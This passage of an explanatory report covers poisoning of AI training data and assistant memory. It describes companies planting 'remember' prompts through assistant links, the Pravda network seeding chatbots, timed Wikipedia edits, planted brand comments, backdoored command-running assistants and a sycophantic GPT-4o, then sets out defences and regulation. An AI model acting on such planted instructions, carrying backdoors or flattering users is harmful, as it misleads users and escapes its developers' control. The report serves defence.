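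The 31 companies behind the prompts worked in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some wrote prompts meant to store whole passages of marketing copy. The practice spread so quickly partly because free software can add these buttons to a website. The software's makers market it as a way to get into an assistant's memory.

This is good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants, but much weaker evidence that they succeed. Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked or whether any assistant's recommendations changed afterwards. It reports that some of the tricks no longer work on its own assistant, Copilot. Its most alarming example, a finance director who signs a multi-year contract on an assistant's biased advice, is invented. The count covers only links in email over 60 days, so it misses buttons on websites.

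Microsoft warns that many of the sites have comment sections, and an assistant that trusts a whole site may also trust what strangers write there. Users can check the assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Companies can search their email for assistant links containing words such as "remember".

A planted note does not change the trained model, but the prompt could still reach the training data. It arrives as if the user had typed it, and ChatGPT and Gemini train on personal users' chats unless those users opt out. A developer could therefore collect many copies of the same advertisement, each apparently from a different customer, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

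### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. Few people read them, so some researchers suspected that they were meant for the software that collects text for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers. Fifty-six of the answers linked directly to the network's articles.

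Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from locations in Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually while describing the claim as disputed or unverified. Most of these references were in answers to narrow questions on topics that reliable news outlets had barely covered. The researchers therefore blame a lack of other sources rather than a successful effort to manipulate the chatbots.

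Much of the gap between the two results comes from the different questions asked. NewsGuard started from claims that the network was known to push, and some of its prompts imitated a person who wanted to produce false content. Alyukov and colleagues' test is small and covers four chatbots at a single point in time. It also does not rule out that the network's owners are trying to influence AI systems, because writing about subjects that nobody else covers would be a good way to do that.

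Both studies mostly concern retrieval, which a developer can stop by blocking the sites. The network's pages may also be in the web archives that developers use for pretraining, but neither study tested whether training on those pages changed a model. The closest experiment used claims that favoured one brand over another, and fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the largest model.

Blocking the sites would not fill the gap in coverage. If the network has published the only articles on an invented event, a chatbot without them has no information about it and should say that it found no reliable source. A developer can test how a chatbot handles such gaps by asking it about obscure false claims with web search on and then off. Errors that appear only with search come from retrieval, while errors that remain without it must come from the model's training data or be made up by the model.

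## What a company collecting training data can do

Few of these companies could stop using strangers' data, because their products learn from ratings, plays, spoken requests and web pages. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* accepts that any recommender open to the public will remain somewhat vulnerable. A company can still make attacks harder and undo much of the damage. Poisoned data is usually easiest to remove before a model has trained on it.

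### Provenance records

A provenance record states where a piece of data came from, who supplied it and what the company did to it. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends keeping these records in a signed, append-only ledger, so that staff can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. If somebody crops a picture, the cropped version gets a new entry that notes the change.

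The ledger helps only after poisoned data has got in, when a company learns that a supplier or a group of accounts has been cheating and has to find everything they contributed. By the FTC's account, Amazon took about four years to get its deletion of location data under control, even though it had collected that data itself.

Keeping a ledger of training data takes storage and engineering time, and it conflicts with privacy, since customers may ask a company to delete their recordings. One solution is to keep only an identifier and a hash of each recording in the ledger and store the audio elsewhere, where staff can delete it.

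Provenance records also do not establish that the data is true. Even a perfect record may show only that a false claim came from a particular blog on a particular day. The NSA guide makes the same point about content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits.

### Hashes

Hashes protect against an attacker who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures, provided the maintainer computed them before the attack and the downloader checks them. Downloaders often skip this check. PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

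The check also discards usable data, because it rejects pictures that a site has merely resized. A perceptual hash would keep more of them, because resizing or re-encoding a picture barely changes its perceptual hash. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider perceptual hashing a real defence.

A company can avoid most of the loss by downloading a dataset once, soon after its release, and always training from that copy. Later domain purchases can't change the copy, although COYO-700M already listed pictures on lapsed domains the day it was released.

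### Random and delayed snapshots

If Wikipedia copied its articles in a random order, an attacker could not time an edit and would have to keep the false text in place all day. Editors of the English edition take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If copying takes 24 hours, the share of bad edits that miss the snapshot is about

$$1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 0.9$$

The remaining 10% is higher than the 6.5% success rate estimated for timed edits, but that estimate was deliberately low. About a third of reversals take more than an hour, so a well-timed edit might succeed about a third of the time, and a random order would cut that to 10%. The defence is weaker if the attacker keeps restoring the edit from new accounts.

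Wikimedia could also freeze a copy, hold it for a day and apply the corrections that editors make in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%, and a snapshot one day older is hardly worse for training. Only trusted editors' corrections should count, because attackers could otherwise use the delay to delete accurate text.

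Neither method stops a false edit that nobody notices, which is most likely in articles that get little attention and in languages with few editors. The methods also would not work for Common Crawl, because nobody reviews the whole web. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would discard a lot of accurate material that only one site has published. One group can also publish the same claim in many places, as the Pravda network has with its 150 sites.

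### Separating comments from articles

Planted comments reach training sets because extraction programs treat them as part of the page. Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text, then either dropping them or filtering them more strictly. Dropping them would keep out most planted comments, but it would also remove useful material, such as corrections under a programming tutorial. It would not remove false text written by a page's owner.

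A developer could give less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, or compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat new comments as suspect. The comparison only works for pages with an earlier copy, and more than a fifth of the pages in Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl were at addresses it had not visited before.

Removing only text that looks like a chat transcript would not be enough. Graf and colleagues planted brand claims as labeled user-assistant conversations, as labeled questions and answers, and as unlabeled text. When the claims made up 0.1% of the training text, each format raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the attacker's brand by 18 or 19 percentage points after pretraining. After fine-tuning, the two labeled formats still raised it by two to three points, and the unlabeled format had no effect.

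Website owners can require a login or limit how fast people post. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments in the researchers' sample, and its default settings allowed anonymous comments when they tested it. Changing those defaults could therefore protect more of the web than any single developer's filter.

### Account checks and caps

Companies that train on users' behaviour can ask new users to confirm a phone number or payment card, or ignore ratings from accounts less than a few weeks old. This stops cheap automated registration but puts off some honest newcomers. It does little against people who sell reviews from their own accounts, or against a fraudster like Michael Smith, who paid others to register for him.

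A company can cap how many examples each account or household adds to the training data. If an attack needs $n$ planted examples and each account can add at most $c$, the attacker needs at least $n/c$ accounts. With a cap of five, planting 250 examples takes at least 50 accounts.

A softer rule than a fixed cap is to count an account's $m$ contributions as $\sqrt{m}$. One account with 200 ratings counts as about 14, ten accounts with 20 ratings each count as about 45, and 200 accounts with one rating each count as 200. The limit therefore works only as well as the checks that make it hard to open more accounts.

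A cap also reduces the influence of the most active honest users, and a household cap gives a family of five the same limit as a person living alone. Requiring many households to agree blocks honest corrections to rare requests, as in the Harbor Lane example.

### Removing copies, fake profiles and outliers

Developers already remove duplicates to save computing time, so this defence takes almost no extra work. It keeps an attacker from gaining influence by publishing the same page thousands of times. In Graf and colleagues' tests it had no effect on planted comments, presumably because the program compared whole pages, and the same comment under 1,000 articles makes 1,000 different pages. Comparing paragraphs would catch exact copies, but an attacker can use a language model to reword each one.

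*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides the filters for fake profiles into three groups. Supervised filters learn from accounts that staff have already identified as fake, so they are weakest against new kinds of attack. Clustering needs no such examples and looks for groups of accounts that behave unusually alike, so it would also catch fans who organise to promote a song. Confidence-based filters estimate how trustworthy each record is.

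Profiles that an attacker computes, or has a language model write, are harder to recognise than the rule-based fakes of the 2000s.

A filter's false alarms do much less harm if the company uses it only to choose training data. Suppose a music service has 10 million genuine accounts and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them. Suspending those 100,000 paying customers would seriously harm the business, but most of them wouldn't notice if the service left their plays out of training. The service can therefore exclude accounts from training on much weaker evidence than it would need to suspend them. Attackers also get no sign that the filter has caught them. However, if the flagged customers share an unusual taste, the recommender would stop learning it.

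Outlier filters remove records that differ from the rest, such as poisoned images with few close neighbours in a CLIP model's representation. They also remove rare but genuine records and miss poison that looks ordinary. Filters that check only a document's form kept nearly all of Poison Fountain's faulty code.

### Testing each batch on trusted data

Nelson and colleagues called their test for poisoned spam "reject on negative impact". The company keeps a small set of data that it trusts, trains one model with a new batch and one without it, and compares the two:

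$$\Delta=A(D\cup B)-A(D)$$

The company can train one model on its existing data and another on the existing data plus the new batch, then compare their accuracy on trusted data. If adding the batch lowers accuracy by more than a set limit, such as half a percentage point, the company rejects the batch.

A company can test each new batch of data by training a model with it and checking the model's performance on trusted data. This works against attacks that make the whole product worse. Each batch needs an extra training run, which is practical for a spam filter but not for a large language model. Staff also have to collect the trusted data themselves and keep it up to date.

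The test can easily miss a backdoor. In the toy shop, the trusted ratings are for genuine products, whose descriptions don't contain the attacker's made-up word. The model makes the same predictions for them with or without the planted batch, so $\Delta$ is exactly zero. A larger trusted set would help only if it happened to include the trigger.

Khan and Abusaqer's backdoors barely lowered accuracy on clean digits. If a company rejected every batch that caused such a small drop, it would also reject many clean batches, because accuracy varies a little from one training run to the next. Some of Clarke and colleagues' poisoned data had no effect until they mixed it with clean examples of the same task, so a company should test the final mixture as well as the separate batches.

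### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the finished model. It was a privacy technique first, but Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that it also limits poisoning. The training program adds random noise, either to the sum it minimises or to the finished parameters, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Training has this property with strength $\epsilon$ if

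$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(M(D')\in S\big)$$

for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible models. $M(D)$ is the model that results from training on $D$. A smaller $\epsilon$ requires more noise and gives more protection.

An attacker who plants $k$ examples turns the clean training set into the poisoned one in $k$ steps, each of which changes one example. Each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, so

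$$P_{\text{poisoned}}\le e^{k\epsilon}\,P_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that recommends the attacker's kettle to a particular customer. Ten planted examples can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With 50, the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. To guarantee that 250 planted documents would less than double the chance, $\epsilon$ would have to be under 0.003. A language model trained with the noise this requires would probably be useless.

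Many systems use a weaker version, which adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the definition. After $k$ examples the limit becomes

$$P_{\text{poisoned}}\le e^{k\epsilon}\,P_{\text{clean}}+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}$$

so an outcome that was impossible with clean data can now become possible.

Ma and colleagues also tested attacks on two kinds of differentially private training. The attacks worked once enough examples were poisoned, but did less damage than the theory allows. This could mean that the protection is stronger than the theory guarantees, or that stronger attacks have yet to be found.

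The guarantee is per example, not per person, so an attacker with 200 ratings on one account has $k=200$. A company can treat everything from one account as a single example, but this requires more noise unless the company also caps each account's contributions. The NSA guide warns that differential privacy can reduce accuracy and that computing costs can make it impractical. Accuracy falls most for rare items, because limiting one fake listener's influence on the model also limits the influence of each of an obscure band's few real listeners.

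The method is most realistic for a simple task with plenty of data, such as recognising ten spoken keywords, or for a small recommender where most items have many ratings.

### Voting among separate models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into slices, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. A hash of each example decides which slice it goes into, so a planted example can affect only one model. If the winning answer gets $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result is certain to survive

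$$\Big\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

planted examples if ties go to the winner. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 100 models classify a recording of a word, and 70 vote for "stop", 20 for "go" and 10 for other words. In the worst case, each planted recording turns one "stop" vote into a "go" vote. After 24 planted recordings the vote is 46 to 44, and after 25 it is tied at 45. The system withstands 25 planted recordings if it breaks ties in favour of "stop" and 24 if it breaks them in favour of "go". Altering an existing recording counts as two changes, since it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different slice.

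The guarantee holds however the poison is designed. It also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The table shows the trade-offs in Levine and Feizi's laboratory tests. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
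|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Small photos of ten kinds of object | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photos of ten kinds of object | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to classify that a model can learn something useful from 20 to 50 examples. With 250 models, each photo classifier trained on only 200 pictures and was so weak that both the accuracy and the guarantee got worse.

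The method loses much less accuracy when an attacker can change only labels, because all the models can learn from every unlabeled picture and the company needs to split only the labels among them. With 1,000 models, accuracy on the photos was 89.0%, and 392 false labels could not change the result for half of the test pictures. This version would suit a company that makes its own recordings but pays outsiders to label them.

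Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested voting on a harder task, with 1.28 million small images and 1,000 classes. A single model chose the right class 52.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with three voting models and 18.3% with 16. Training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model, because the researchers made each of the 16 smaller, but answering took six to eight times as long.

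Voting also gave some protection beyond its guarantee, which covers at most eight planted pictures when 16 models vote. When Wang and Feizi planted 32 pictures with a black square as the trigger, the attack success rate was 70% against a single model and 23% against the 16 voting together. With 128 planted pictures, the rates were 95% and 84%, so voting helped much less.

A company can estimate how many slices to split its data into, with one model trained on each, by training a model on a small part of the data and checking its accuracy. If a keyword spotter trained on a million recordings works nearly as well when trained on 10,000, the company can probably use 100 slices. The computing is also manageable for a small recommender, but all of an account's activity should go into the same slice so that one fake user affects only one model. The recommender also needs enough users for each slice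 to contain people with similar tastes, which a shop with 943 customers would not have.

Voting doesn't suit a large language model. The developer would have to run 100 models, each trained on 1% of the text, for every answer. Two models also rarely write exactly the same answer, so few votes would match.

### Testing and releasing a model

A company cannot test every possible trigger, but it can test the subjects that somebody would pay to influence. A chatbot company could swap rival brands' names in otherwise identical answers and check that the model treats them alike, as Graf and colleagues did. A music service could track a sample of obscure songs and investigate any that suddenly appear in many people's recommendations. Staff have to choose these tests and also keep them off the public web, because the next model may otherwise train on them.

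In a staged release, the company gives the new model to a small random group of customers and compares them with customers still using the old one, as Amazon did with its request-rewriting system. This catches common errors before most customers encounter them, but is likely to miss rare ones. If one request in a million concerns the poisoned subject, a trial of 100,000 requests has about a 10% chance of including one. An attacker with a secret trigger can wait until the trial is over to use it. The comparison should also include measures that the model was not trained on, unlike the thumbs-up ratings in OpenAI's trials of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

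A company that saves earlier versions of its model can quickly undo a bad release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If a recommender updates every ten minutes, the company can't keep every version, but it could keep hourly copies for a day and daily copies for two months, 84 in total. Two months is a sensible minimum because Amazon took a median of 53 days to delete a fake review, so a company that kept only last week's version might have no clean one.

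### Removing known poison

Rolling a music recommender back two months to undo poisoning would also lose what it had learned since then about new songs and changing tastes. A better repair is to restore the last clean version and retrain it on the later logs without the fake accounts, which requires good records of where the data came from. Those logs would still contain genuine users' clicks on the poisoned recommendations, so the company may also have to leave out that period's data for the promoted item.

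The effects of poisoned data are much easier to remove when the product stores what it learned as counts or lists, such as Alexa's table of rewrites, because staff can correct an entry without retraining a model.

A company that bought its model may have no training data to clean. Reese and colleagues describe two ways to search such a model for backdoors. Weight analysis checks the parameters for statistical oddities. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models to compare, but the oddities are too faint to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing, but was arguably the most successful method in the US programme's contests.

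Both methods have trouble with large language models, and a method that works on images often fails on language. There are too many possible texts to search, and the trigger may be an idea or the course of a conversation, not a fixed phrase. The searches also turn up accidental backdoors, such as a learned association between cows and grass, which may be worth fixing anyway.

Because no repair can guarantee a clean model, Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful sourcing with filters on the running system and continuous monitoring. A company can also limit what a poisoned model can do. For example, requiring a person to approve any command to download and run a program would prevent most of the harm from backdoored assistants like those Hu and colleagues trained.

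### Official guidance and law

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the NSA guide on 22 May 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, co-wrote the guide and recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Much of the advice also applies to makers of music apps and smart speakers.

The guide lists ten practices. It recommends reliable sources with provenance records, hashes, and digital signatures on every change to the data. The others are trusted computing systems, access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. Most of these protect data from intruders and dishonest staff. They do much less against a stranger who submits a fake rating through the normal form, because a signature would show only that the rating hasn't changed since it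 arrived.

Two of the guide's other recommendations are more relevant to poisoning. One is that buyers consider requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of known poisoned data. Such a certificate doesn't cover undiscovered poisoning, but a supplier has to keep proper records to sign one honestly. The other is to run new checks whenever new data or user feedback goes into a model.

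NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives companies and regulators a common vocabulary and is meant to inform later standards. According to the summary in the OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), it classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and also covers defences. A company can use the taxonomy as a checklist when working out who could write to its training data, but it is not a set of legal requirements.

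The EU AI Act's main requirements on poisoning apply only to high-risk systems. As Segre's *Envenenar la IA* (2026) explains, Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data, and Article 10 requires their providers to check where the data came from and how they collected it. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary music or shopping recommendations.

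The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Older compliance guides give the original dates, so a company should check the Act's current consolidated text.

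### Where to start

A small firm that buys or downloads its data should first keep its own copy, with hashes and a note of where each part came from. It should then test the model trained on the final mixture against data its own staff collected, and keep the previous model ready to restore. These steps need little money or expertise. If the product chooses between a few answers and the firm has plenty of data, it is also worth trying a vote among models trained on separate parts of that data.

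A recommender platform should first cap each account's influence and set a waiting period for new accounts, especially on items with few ratings. Next, it should leave suspicious activity out of training, on weaker evidence than it would require to suspend an account. It also needs about two months of saved versions and logs, because it will discover some fakes late.

A voice-assistant maker should first protect rare requests and requests that usually fail. It should require many separate households to agree before it changes an answer for everyone, and have staff review sudden agreement about a request that has been failing. For purchased recordings, it should check the labels on a random sample, and it could use voting for its keyword spotter. It should also check separately for swapped recordings in voice login.

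A language-model developer should first record the source of every document and separate comments from articles, because retraining every time it finds a problem would be too expensive. It should use delayed copies of Wikipedia where it can, and limit how much feedback it accepts from each account, applying that limit before it removes users' identities. Before release, it should test the model on obscure subjects that somebody would profit from distorting. If the model can run commands, the developer should require a person's approval for the dangerous ones, since no current test can show that a large model has no backdoor.
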